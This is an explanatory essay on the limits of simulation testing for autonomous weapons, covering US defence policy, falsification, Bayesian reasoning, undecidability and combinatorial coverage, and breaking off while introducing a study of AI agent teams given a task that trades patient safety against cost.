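# Why finite simulation scenarios cannot establish the absence of unanticipated weapon behaviors

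## What a simulated weapons test is and what it is asked to show

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human input once a person has switched it on. Militaries test such weapons in computer simulation because live trials are few, costly and dangerous. A simulation can stage thousands of situations for each one that a firing range can. Sometimes a weapon passes every scenario, and people can easily move from that result to the much larger claim that it will do nothing unexpected when soldiers use it.

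Passing a simulated test does not show that a weapon has no unanticipated behaviors. It is evidence of how the weapon behaves in that scenario and, to an uncertain extent, in similar ones. Testers can run only a finite number of scenarios, while a battlefield can combine weather, traffic and enemy action in far more ways. They can also flag only the conduct that someone thought to write a rule against. The problem is worse for software that learned its behavior from data, because it may respond differently to two situations that look alike to a person. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because of their sensitivity to small changes in input, and warns that test teams cannot readily generalize from particular tests.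 The department's companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists "unknown performance in untested scenarios" as a consequence of black-box components, whose inner workings testers cannot follow.

### How a test campaign works

A scenario is one simulated situation in which the environment, the other actors, the mission orders and the timing of events are all fully specified. A test campaign is the finite set of scenarios that testers run on one version of a system. It is limited to one version because a software update produces a different system, and the old system's passes do not automatically carry over to it.

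A hypothetical air-defense battery protects an airfield. Its radar detects incoming objects, its software decides which are threats, and it automatically fires interceptor missiles at those. Its testers have chosen 20 environmental and tactical factors that could plausibly change its behavior, and have divided each into five levels. For rain, for example, the levels are none, light, moderate, heavy and cloudburst.

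| Group | Factors, each with five levels |
|---|---|
| Incoming objects | number; speed; altitude; size on radar; direction of approach; spacing in time |
| Enemy interference | number of decoys; strength of jamming |
| Surroundings | rain; stray radar echoes from the ground |
| Other air traffic | friendly aircraft; civil aircraft; share of aircraft with a working identification transponder |
| The battery itself | condition of the radar; delay on the data link; interceptors left; calibration error; load on the processor |
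| Orders | engagement rule in force; size of the defended zone |

Choosing one level for each factor gives one combination, and there are far more combinations than any campaign could run. To turn a combination into a scenario, the testers or their software must also set where each aircraft starts and exactly when each event happens.

The system under test is the battery's decision software, ideally the same build the army would field, connected to a simulator instead of its real radar and launchers. The simulator moves the simulated aircraft and missiles, computes what the radar would have received, sends those readings to the software, receives its commands and advances the clock. It repeats this cycle many times for each simulated second. A scenario generator supplies the situations. It may work through a list written by officers, step through combinations of levels, draw situations at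 random, or use the results of earlier runs to search for problems.

In a single run, the generator might specify four missiles approaching from the north in moderate rain while a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder crosses their path. The simulator produces the radar echoes. The battery's software groups the echoes into five tracks, labels four of them hostile and assigns an interceptor to each. The simulator then calculates where the interceptors fly and what they hit. The whole sequence goes into a log.

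A pass/fail check, which engineers call a test oracle, is the rule that decides whether a simulated run counts as acceptable. For the battery, the rule might be that no missile reached the airfield and no interceptor flew at a friendly or civil aircraft. The computer applies the rule to the log of every run, which makes large campaigns possible because no team could watch all the runs.

The test team then reports to a reviewer, the official or board that decides whether the weapon may go forward. Suppose the team ran 10,000 scenarios and the battery passed all of them. The reviewer may see that total, perhaps with a breakdown by weather and type of threat, and a description of the simulator. Anything the pass/fail check had no rule for can now be found only if the team kept the logs and someone goes back to read them.

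U.S. Department of Defense policy, as the department summarizes it in the autonomy guidebook, calls for verification (checking that the program does what its designers specified) and validation (checking that it matches the real world well enough) throughout a simulator's life. It also calls for official accreditation for a specific intended use. Accrediting a simulator for predicting an interceptor's flight, for example, does not cover its modeling of how rain changes a small drone's radar echo.

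Tests that involve a simulator can be fully simulated or mixed. Testers distinguish live elements, in which real people use real equipment, from virtual elements, in which real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive elements, in which both the people and the equipment are simulated. In a fully simulated campaign, everything around the battery's software is artificial. In a mixed test, the real battery and its crew might track one real target drone on a range while a computer adds thirty simulated missiles to the same data stream. The mixed test brings in real electronics, weather and human reactions, including some that no programmer thought to model. But it runs in real time, and safety rules limit what the testers may shoot at, so a program will usually have far fewer mixed runs than fully simulated ones. Both sets of runs are finite, and both raise the question of what a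 series of passes can prove.

### Three claims a tester might make

A tester may want to use simulation results to support any of three different claims, and can easily shift from one to another without noticing.

An occurrence claim is a statement that some behavior happens, for example that the battery fires on a friendly helicopter in heavy rain and under jamming. One recorded run is enough to show that the software does this in the simulator. Whether the real battery would do the same depends on how faithful the simulator is.

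A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often a behavior happens, for example, that the battery fires on friendly aircraft in fewer than one in 100,000 engagements. To support such a figure, the tester needs both a count of passes and the operational distribution, which is how often each kind of situation will occur in real use. If the battery makes its mistake only in cloudbursts, the rate will be much lower in a desert than on a monsoon coast with the same software. Because the runs are a sample, the tester must also attach a confidence level to the figure.

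An absence claim is a statement that a behavior never happens. The claim that the battery never fires on friendly aircraft covers the whole state space, meaning every combination of outside conditions and internal states the system could be in, including those nobody has simulated.

These examples all concern a known type of failure. People who build air defenses worry about shooting at their own side, so they can list that failure, write a check for it and design scenarios that might provoke it. Unanticipated behavior, by contrast, is something the weapon does that its designers and testers neither intended nor listed as a possibility to check. Suppose the battery destroys a missile, mistakes the falling wreckage for a new attack, and fires at the wreckage until it has no interceptors left. If no second wave arrives before the run ends, the battery passes even though this behavior occurred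 in the simulation, because no missile reached the airfield and no friendly aircraft was harmed.

Unanticipated behavior is different from unintended engagement, which is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The two can overlap, as they do in the wreckage case. But when a battery shoots down a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder, the engagement is unintended even though everyone foresaw that kind of error. A battery that shuts down its radar whenever two aircraft cross in front of a storm is behaving in a way its makers did not anticipate, without attacking anything.

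The claim that a weapon "will do nothing unexpected" means that it will not behave in unanticipated ways in any situation it could meet. This covers every kind of behavior, including kinds that nobody has yet described well enough to write a test for.

### What weapons reviews ask for

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls for testing, training and doctrine that provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and that they are robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The section on testing requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic trials, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Engineers ordinarily use "emergent behavior" to mean behavior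 that arises from the interaction of a system's parts and that they might not predict from any one part. The directive does not define the phrase or prescribe a method for the analysis or an amount of testing.

When developers change a weapon after its initial operational tests, the policy requires testers to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Testers must also identify any new operating states that the change has introduced.

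The policy requires that failures be minimized, not that they be proved impossible. Its glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never fires would not meet the standard. This is much closer to a claim about the rate of failures than a claim that there are none, though the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Before a weapon subject to senior review enters service, the reviewers must also verify that testers have shown how quickly engineers can reprogram it to correct unintended behaviors found in later operations. The officials who wrote that rule probably did not expect testing to find every such behavior.

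The scrutiny the notional battery would receive depends partly on whether its crew can stop an engagement. Normally, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The directive exempts from this review certain weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they fire at equipment, not people, and that an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The battery would need the review if its crew could not interrupt it, unless the deputy secretary of defense granted a waiver for urgent military need. The testing requirements apply with or without the review.

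On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. This is the policy's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary of defense asking how the department would offset the risks of any revision that compressed testing. The update was still pending in late July, when the law and policy journal Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ran out on September 3, so a newer text may have replaced the January 2023 provisions described above.

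The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". For the battery, that would mean conditions beyond the ranges its testers chose for their 20 factors.

The corresponding duty in international law comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It conducts legal reviews under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires one whenever a military service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense requires the review to cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the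 law of war.

A lawyer reviewing the battery would want to know, among other things, whether its operators can direct it at military targets and keep it from attacking airliners. That depends on how the machine behaves, so the lawyer has to rely on the engineers' test report. Article 36 sets no number of scenarios or level of confidence for judging that report. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a state must assess the normal use it anticipates at the time of the review, and need not foresee every possible misuse. This is narrower than a literal reading of "all circumstances", which could seem to require an absence claim covering every situation the weapon might ever meet. The narrower reading leaves a reviewer fewer situations to consider, but it does not settle how much a finite set of tests can establish about the weapon's behavior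 in them.

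## Why one failure proves more than any number of passes

Suppose the air-defense battery passes 10,000 scenarios and then, in the next one, fires on a friendly helicopter. That single run proves, at least for the simulator, that the battery can behave in an unanticipated way, and it refutes the claim that it has no such behaviors. The 10,000 passes could not prove that claim, because each one rules out a failure in only one situation. Unless the testers have some reason to connect the untested situations with the ones they ran, a failure in any untested situation remains logically possible.

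### Popper on refuting general statements

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a passed test supports a theory only for the time being, because a later test can always overturn it. He called a theory that had survived severe tests "corroborated", but denied that passed tests could show it to be true or even probable.

Popper traced this to a logical asymmetry in universal statements such as "all swans are white". No set of individual observations entails such a statement, but a single observation can contradict it. The refutation uses modus tollens: if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. If a battery never fires on friendly aircraft, the log of a test run will contain no such shot, so a log that contains one disproves "never". Testers cannot infer "never" from clean logs, because a battery that fires on friendly aircraft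 only in cloudbursts would also produce clean logs if nobody simulated a cloudburst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place does not establish that there are none elsewhere.

Popper conceded that someone who wants to keep a theory can always call the experiment unreliable, or add a special assumption that explains the result away. His answer was a rule of method that scientists should not rescue theories in this way. In a weapons program the simulator is the obvious thing to blame, since a simulated failure carries over to the real battery only if the simulator is faithful enough. Under a version of Popper's rule, a manager who dismisses a failure because the simulator models rain badly should also stop counting the passes in simulated rain, since they came from the same model.

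### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of the point in computing is Edsger Dijkstra's remark in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". People usually quote the line on its own, but Dijkstra presented it as a corollary of a worked example about hardware.

Dijkstra's university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, and its users needed only that fraction to be right. But they did not know in advance which those would be, so they had to require every multiplication to be correct. The buyer of an air-defense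 battery is in much the same position, because the battery may fight only a handful of engagements and nobody can tell the testers which ones.

Dijkstra directed the argument at black-box testing, in which testers know nothing about a mechanism's structure. They can only sample cases, and may miss whole classes of critical ones. As a remedy, he described in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, how an engineer who studies the structure may be able to show that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well", which leaves far fewer cases to test.

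### When finite tests do prove absence

If the possible inputs are few enough, testers can try them all. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* uses this as an exception to Dijkstra's remark. For example, a programmer could check a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today. A computer could easily test all of these roughly 7.3 million dates, and if every answer were correct, that would prove the function has no errors in that range.

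The proof holds only if the testers have counted the cases correctly. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) call a program correct on an input only if it executes correctly every time it receives that input, because some programs give different results on identical inputs. For a program with memory, they define an input to include either the whole sequence of inputs or the program's stored internal state. A battery that holds its fire when a helicopter appears at dawn may fire on the same helicopter after six hours of tracking decoys, so these are two cases. The pass/fail check must also detect every wrong result.

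Finite tests can also prove absence when engineers have established a rule that extends each result to nearby untested cases. Suppose the battery gives each object a threat score between 0 and 1 and fires at 0.8 or above. Engineers have proved from the software's formula that, with everything else held fixed, the score cannot change by more than 0.02 for each meter per second of speed. If an object at 200 meters per second scores 0.5, no otherwise identical object whose speed differs by less than 15 meters per second can reach 0.8. Testers could then cover every speed from 50 to 1,000 meters per second with 39 tests spaced 25 meters per second apart, provided none scored above 0.5.

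The engineers have to derive the 0.02 limit from the software's structure. They cannot infer it from the test results, because the limit is a universal statement, and one steep jump between two tested speeds would make it false.

Anti-lock brakes are simple enough for ordinary testing. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, note that an anti-lock system decides whether to pump the brakes by applying fairly simple thresholds to an easily understood sensor. If the control rule is a single threshold, testers can step through the sensor's range and know what happens between the steps, because every reading on the same side of the threshold gets the same response. The IDA team said traditional testing worked for these brakes because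 the state space has few dimensions. They expected it to stop working as cars gained more sensors and their software combined more of the readings to control steering, acceleration and braking.

This is a judgment about engineering practice, not a proof that anti-lock brakes are safe on every road. Testing every sensor reading shows how the controller responds to each one, but the right response may depend on something the sensor does not measure. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle deciding how to brake. Feedback from its drive wheels might not be enough in all conditions, and the vehicle might brake significantly better on ice if it also had data on temperature, recent weather or the road surface.

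### Why software often lacks such regularity

Engineers outside software rely on regularity all the time. A sound bridge that carries a 40-tonne truck will also carry a 30-tonne truck in the same place, and its designers can add a margin by planning for loads heavier than any it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that such arguments depend on a basic continuity in the system and on identifiable stress factors, and that software normally lacks both. A small change in input can send a program down a different branch of its code. Software failures come from what they call "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", not from too much of some recognizable stress.

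Suppose the battery's software keeps its tracks in a table with 64 slots, and a programming error makes the 65th track overwrite the first. The battery handles 10, 30 and 64 objects correctly. Those runs give no sign that an incoming missile will disappear from the table when there are 65. A programmer who reads the code could spot the limit and test on both sides of it, which is how Dijkstra thought knowing a program's internal structure could help.

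That help is much harder to get from software that learned its behavior from data. Training adjusts a very large number of weights, and no line of code marks where the behavior changes. Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software in general, and their argument needs some adjustment for neural networks, whose scores often vary continuously with the input. Continuity is little use to a tester if a tiny change in the input can raise the score steeply, and the final decision still switches abruptly between firing and holding fire. Engineers can prove limits on how fast a network's output changes, but for large networks these limits are often too loose to rule out a failure between one test and the next. Sparrow and colleagues cite "highly nonlinear responses to changes in inputs" and the number of states as reasons why testers will be unable to cover an autonomous system's decisions either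 exhaustively or by statistical sampling.

### Clean tests are still evidence

The 10,000 passes are still some evidence that the battery is not prone to firing on friendly helicopters, because a varied set of scenarios would probably have exposed that tendency. Popper would have objected to expressing the strength of this evidence as a probability. But a reviewer has to decide whether to field the weapon, and a defensible degree of belief is more useful for that decision than a reminder that the question remains open.

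Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that the battery has some behavior. Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that the campaign would reveal the behavior if the battery had it. If the campaign never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result the probability that the battery has the behavior is

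*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If 200 of 1,000 battery designs have the behavior, a design picked at random has a 20% prior probability of having it. All 800 designs without the behavior pass, and so do any of the 200 whose behavior the campaign doesn't detect.

| Detection probability | Designs that have the behavior but pass | Designs that lack it and pass | Chance that a passing design has it |
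|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 800 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 800 | 18% |
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

How much a clean result should reassure a reviewer depends on the campaign's detection probability, which the reviewer can't work out from the number of passes alone. Suppose testers draw 10,000 scenarios independently and all of them pass. If the behavior shows up in about one scenario in 4,300, the detection probability is 0.9, and the clean result should reassure the reviewer a good deal. If it shows up in about one in 95,000, the detection probability is 0.1, and the result should barely change the reviewer's mind. As long as the detection probability is below 1, a clean result never brings the chance of the behavior down to zero unless it was already zero.

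The prior probability that a program is fault-free also matters, and a statistical confidence level leaves it out. Bertolino and Strigini imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 are fault-free, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. If a program passes, someone could call it fault-free "with 95% confidence". But about 490 of the 9,800 faulty programs also pass, along with the 200 fault-free ones, so a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being fault-free. They add that after a few successful tests, the confidence level would be the same for a program written by notoriously incompetent developers as for one written by the best company in the field.

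Testers can reasonably estimate the detection probability for a familiar danger, such as firing on friendly aircraft, because they know roughly which conditions provoke the mistake and have a check that catches it. They don't know what would trigger a behavior that nobody has imagined, or whether the pass/fail check would detect it. The check in the falling wreckage case had no rule against what the battery did, so the detection probability was zero no matter how many scenarios the team ran.

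Testers can estimate detection probability by planting known errors in a program and counting how many the tests find. Bertolino and Strigini think this is reasonable for small procedures, where simple planted errors may resemble real ones. They don't trust the estimates for large systems, where many failures come from subtle mismatches between modules, because these mismatches are hard to imitate. They also expect debugging to lower the detection probability, because testers tend to find and remove the most easily triggered faults first. If the team then repeats the same kind of test on the corrected battery, a clean result is weaker evidence that no faults remain than the first campaign's figures would imply.

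### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that, for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always correctly report, in finite time, whether it has that property. This limits how far engineers can avoid the problem by writing a program that reads the battery's code and reports whether it could ever misbehave. The theorem applies to a program's results, not its text, so a procedure can still count lines of code.

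The reason is easiest to see from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, go through the classic proof that no procedure can answer it in every case. Suppose there were a procedure that could. A programmer could use it to build a contrary program, which takes another program as input and checks whether that program would finish when given its own code. If it would, the contrary program runs forever, and if it would not, the contrary program stops. Given its own code, the contrary program would finish if and only if it did not finish. This is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

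A perfect checker for weapons software is impossible because an engineer could use it to determine whether any given program finishes, which no procedure can do for every program. The engineer would write weapon software that first runs the program and then, if it finishes, fires on a friendly aircraft. The checker would report this fault only if the program finishes.

Englert and colleagues extend the result to programs whose every run is certain to end quickly. Even for these, no general procedure can decide whether some input would make the program execute a given instruction, which in a weapon might be the command to fire. Their proof uses a program that takes an input of *n* characters, simulates the first *n* steps of another program, and executes the instruction only if that other program has finished by then. A tester who tries longer and longer inputs will eventually find one that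 triggers the instruction, if any exists. If none exists, every test will pass, but no number of passes alone can establish that no input triggers the instruction.

Rice's theorem rules out a verification method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out verifying a particular program. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The theorem also permits an analysis tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the undecidable cases may be rare or artificial. They would prefer that nobody develop lethal autonomous weapons, but they recommend requiring producers to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification.

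The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. The battery's computer has fixed memory and so a finite number of possible states, which means a procedure that traced all of them would in principle reach an answer. In practice there are too many states to trace, far more than there are inputs to Dijkstra's multiplier. A single kilobyte of memory, or 8,000 bits, has 2<sup>8,000</sup> possible contents, a number more than 2,400 digits long.

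## How the number of possible scenarios outgrows any test campaign

The air-defense battery's 20 factors, at five levels each, give 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, combinations. At a million simulated engagements a day, trying each combination once would take about 260,000 years. Some combinations are impossible or obviously irrelevant, but even if the testers could exclude 999 of every 1,000, running the rest would take about 260 years.

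A million runs a day is a generous assumption. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that some decision software runs realistically only in real time. If an engagement lasts ten minutes and testers cannot speed it up, a million runs a day would take about 7,000 simulators running continuously. The department also describes faster simulation as a way to examine trillions of scenarios, but a trillion runs would cover about 1% of the battery's combinations.

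Those 95 trillion combinations cover the conditions of an engagement but not the order of events within it. Suppose that at each of ten moments the enemy can press on, turn away, release a decoy or switch on a jammer. That makes 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible sequences for every combination, or about 10<sup>20</sup> scenarios in all. At a million runs a day, running them all would take about 270 billion years, some 20 times the age of the universe.

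The battery's memory multiplies the number of scenarios further. If the software is already tracking ten objects when an engagement begins, and has labeled each one hostile, friendly or unknown, it can start the same engagement in 59,049 different states. Soldiers will not restart the software before every attack, so restarting it before every test run would leave these states untested. A second battery beside the first has its own radar condition, link delay, interceptor stock, calibration error and processor load, which multiplies the count by another 3,125, to nearly 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Sparrow and colleagues note that if a system goes on learning after it enters service, engineers will struggle even to predict which states it could reach.

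These totals depend on how finely the testers divide each factor. With three levels per factor instead of five, there would be only 3.5 billion static combinations, and the testers could run them all in under ten years. But they would have to leave out two levels of every factor, such as two of the five kinds of rain.

### The Pentagon's estimate and the problem of sampling

In the guidebook's discussion of test coverage, the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. That estimate looks low given the department's own list of factors, which includes ten weather conditions, such as humidity, wind and sun angle, and eight terrain features, such as vegetation, obstacles and snow. Those 18 factors alone, at five levels each, give 3.8 trillion combinations. The list also includes vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife,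 radio traffic, friendly forces and possible enemy actions, and the department adds that different distances and timings are in effect different inputs.

The department therefore advises testers to start with single components, run large batches of cheap simulations to find where performance changes, and save the slower, more accurate tests for those conditions. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but it relies on the cheap simulations to show which conditions testers can safely skip. The department warns that methods that can examine many circumstances do so by making simplifying assumptions that reduce their accuracy.

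Sparrow and colleagues at IDA expect statistical sampling, like exhaustive testing, to fail, partly because there are so many states. A large number of states would not by itself rule out a representative sample. A random poll of 1,000 people has about the same margin of error in a country of 3 million as in one of 300 million. But pollsters can draw from a known population, whereas the IDA team expects the relevant distribution of situations to be unknown for autonomous systems, even without an enemy. The team also doubts that designed experiments, which test a limited set of conditions and use statistics to estimate what happens in the others, can guarantee adequate coverage.

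Even a perfectly representative sample can miss a behavior that depends on several conditions at once, and the risk grows with the number of conditions. If each factor has five levels and a fault appears only at particular levels of three factors, one random combination in 125 will trigger it, and 10,000 runs will produce it about 80 times. If the fault depends on seven factors, only one combination in 78,125 will trigger it, and 10,000 runs have a 12% chance of producing it even once.

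### Covering arrays

Combinatorial testing relies on failures being triggered by only a few factors at a time. Testers make sure that every combination of a few factors appears in at least one run, rather than trying every full combination. Pairwise testing covers every pair of levels for every two factors, and *t*-way testing does the same for every group of *t* factors. A covering array is a table of runs that achieves this.

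For example, three of the battery's factors, cut down to two levels each, have eight full combinations. Four runs are enough to cover every pair:

| Run | Rain | Jamming | Helicopter's transponder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | off | working |
| 2 | none | on | broken |
| 3 | heavy | off | broken |
| 4 | heavy | on | working |

If the battery fires on the helicopter whenever there is jamming and a broken transponder, run 2 will expose the fault. If the fault also requires heavy rain, the battery will pass all four runs, because none of them combines all three conditions.

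The savings grow rapidly with the number of factors. There are 38,760 ways to choose six of the battery's 20 factors, and each group of six has 5<sup>6</sup>, or 15,625, possible settings, so six-way coverage requires about 606 million combinations. But every run sets all 20 factors, so it covers one setting for each of the 38,760 groups. If the runs could cover every combination without repeating any, 15,625 runs would be enough.

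Perfect packing may not be possible, but the testers would never need more than about 316,000 runs. If they picked that many at random, they would on average leave slightly less than one of the 606 million combinations uncovered. Since the average is below one, at least one set of 316,000 runs must cover them all. The simulators could finish those runs in less than eight hours.

Real arrays also grow slowly as testers add factors. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)*, from the US government's measurement laboratory, lists the sizes of arrays that give four-way coverage when every factor has six levels. Ten factors take 3,713 runs and 20 factors take 6,015. Over the same range, the number of possible combinations rises from about 60 million to 3.7 quadrillion.

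*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) provides the case for testing combinations of no more than six conditions. It examined how many conditions triggered recorded software failures, analyzing 329 error reports from a large NASA data-management system and comparing them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure took four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and no failure took more than six.

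If no fault in a system needs more than six conditions to occur, then tests that cover every six-way combination will trigger every fault. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it still does not guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues wrote, however, that testers can never know in advance how many conditions a system's faults will require, and suggested relying on a long failure history from similar systems. Autonomous weapons that use learned software have little such history.

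The records also contain only failures that someone noticed. A fault that requires nine conditions at once will rarely occur, and engineers will have trouble reproducing it when it does. Of the 342 medical recalls in the data, 233 had too little detail to count the conditions. The finding is good evidence that most software faults are simple, but much weaker evidence that complicated ones do not exist.

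### Learned software and sequences of decisions

NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page last updated in June 2026, extends the six-factor finding to self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines. It cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. It also quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way coverage found every type of fault on the researchers' list, while random testing and directed search did not always do so. These examples fit the rule but are a weak test of it, since the comparison cannot count a type of fault that no method found.

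Results were less encouraging for the Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human intervention. Kuhn and colleagues report that testing all pairs of input values detected more than 80% of two classes of bug in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in the engine and the interfaces. The testers did not investigate how many conditions it took to trigger the remaining bugs.

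In a direct trial on neural networks, Wan and Wang (2026, *M3-Test*) tested four models that answer questions about pictures, using 1,500 questions for each. They degraded the pictures in five ways, such as blur and noise, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. They ran every question under all 400 combinations, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

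For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, the researchers took the questions that the models answered correctly in their original form and under every single type of degradation. When picture and wording were both degraded, fewer than 0.6% of the answers were wrong, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed under at least one of the 400 conditions. Pairwise covering arrays of 25 runs found, on average, only 53% of these vulnerable questions for one model and 57% for the other, compared with about 44% for random selection. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers retested them, so chance variation explains little of the gap.

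This does not refute the six-factor rule, because the experiment had only four factors (the type and strength of each degradation), and covering all four together would have meant running all 400 conditions. The more serious problem is the rule's assumption that once the right conditions come together, the failure occurs whatever the other factors are. In the experiment, the same condition broke the answer to one question and left most others intact. Failure also depended on the particular picture and question, and testers cannot reduce a picture to a factor with five levels. The models were small and none of them controlled a weapon, so the percentages do not carry over to the battery. But a battery that uses a neural network to classify radar echoes could have the same weakness, with failures that depend on the particular echo.

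Average performance is easier to predict. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested neural networks on five tasks, including recognizing traffic signs, with one or two disturbances at a time. It then used those results to train a second model to predict accuracy under three or four disturbances together. The second model's overall error was below 7%, and it saved 60% to 80% of the computation. In the harshest region, where three disturbances were all fairly severe, the largest error was about 11 percentage points. A reviewer could use such a method to estimate how often the battery misclassifies aircraft in rain, jamming and clutter combined, but not to identify which aircraft it will misclassify.

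Sequences cause a separate problem. Kuhn and colleagues warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for real-time software and other software in which the order of events matters. Suppose each approaching decoy slightly lowers the battery software's threshold for firing, and after ten decoys in a row it fires at anything that moves. Testers could treat the enemy's choice at each moment as a factor, but six-way coverage guarantees only that they test every combination of choices at any six moments, so they could miss the one sequence in about a million that contains ten decoys. Testers also cannot always write the sequence down in advance, as a covering array requires, because a realistic enemy responds to what the battery has just done.

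### Missing factors and values between levels

A coverage figure describes only the factors that testers listed. Lanus and Freeman warn in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025) that coverage results can mislead if testers include unimportant factors or leave out important ones. They describe a method for finding which factors matter. Engineers train a model on data that lacks one combination of features, test it on data with and without that combination, and repeat the process for other combinations. For a system that identified aircraft in satellite images, the hour of day and the type of landscape affected the results and the maximum viewing angle did not, but the method can rank only factors that somebody has recorded.

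The battery's list of 20 factors doesn't include falling wreckage, which an earlier example showed the battery could mistake for a new attack. Suppose the testers have achieved 100% six-way coverage, and someone then proposes the amount of wreckage in the air as a twenty-first factor with five levels. If every earlier run began with no wreckage and the simulator produced none, coverage drops to 77%, with about 194 million combinations untested, even though neither the battery nor its test results have changed.

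Covering arrays also require discrete values, so testers have to divide continuous quantities such as speed into ranges and assume that one value represents the rest of its range. Without a proven limit like the one on the battery's threat score, they can miss a fault that occurs only between two tested speeds. They can also miss faults triggered by values outside the tested range. Kuhn and colleagues cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4 and made a numerical conversion in the software fail. A single condition triggered that failure, but testers who had drawn their values from Ariane 4 flights would have missed it at any strength of coverage.

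A system that passes under the harshest conditions can still fail under milder ones. In Wan and Wang's tests of the two Qwen models, 11% to 14% of the questions that also survived every combination of maximum strengths failed somewhere else among the 400 conditions. For one model, more than half of the vulnerable questions that the maximum-strength tests had missed failed when the picture was at its most degraded and the wording was one step below the maximum. The weaker edits to the wording could change different letters from the stronger ones, so they were not simply milder versions. Similarly, two simulated storms labeled "heavy rain" can have their densest cells in different places.

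### Several units at once

Suppose two batteries defend neighboring zones, and each has passed its own test campaign. One fires an interceptor that crosses into the other's zone, and the other battery mistakes it for an incoming missile. No scenario in either campaign included another battery's interceptor, so more runs of the same kind could not have revealed the problem. The Department of Defense tells testers to examine components and systems together, but says this integration testing is not enough to detect every emergent behavior.

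Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured how much behavior can change between one unit and a group. They gave programming tasks to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

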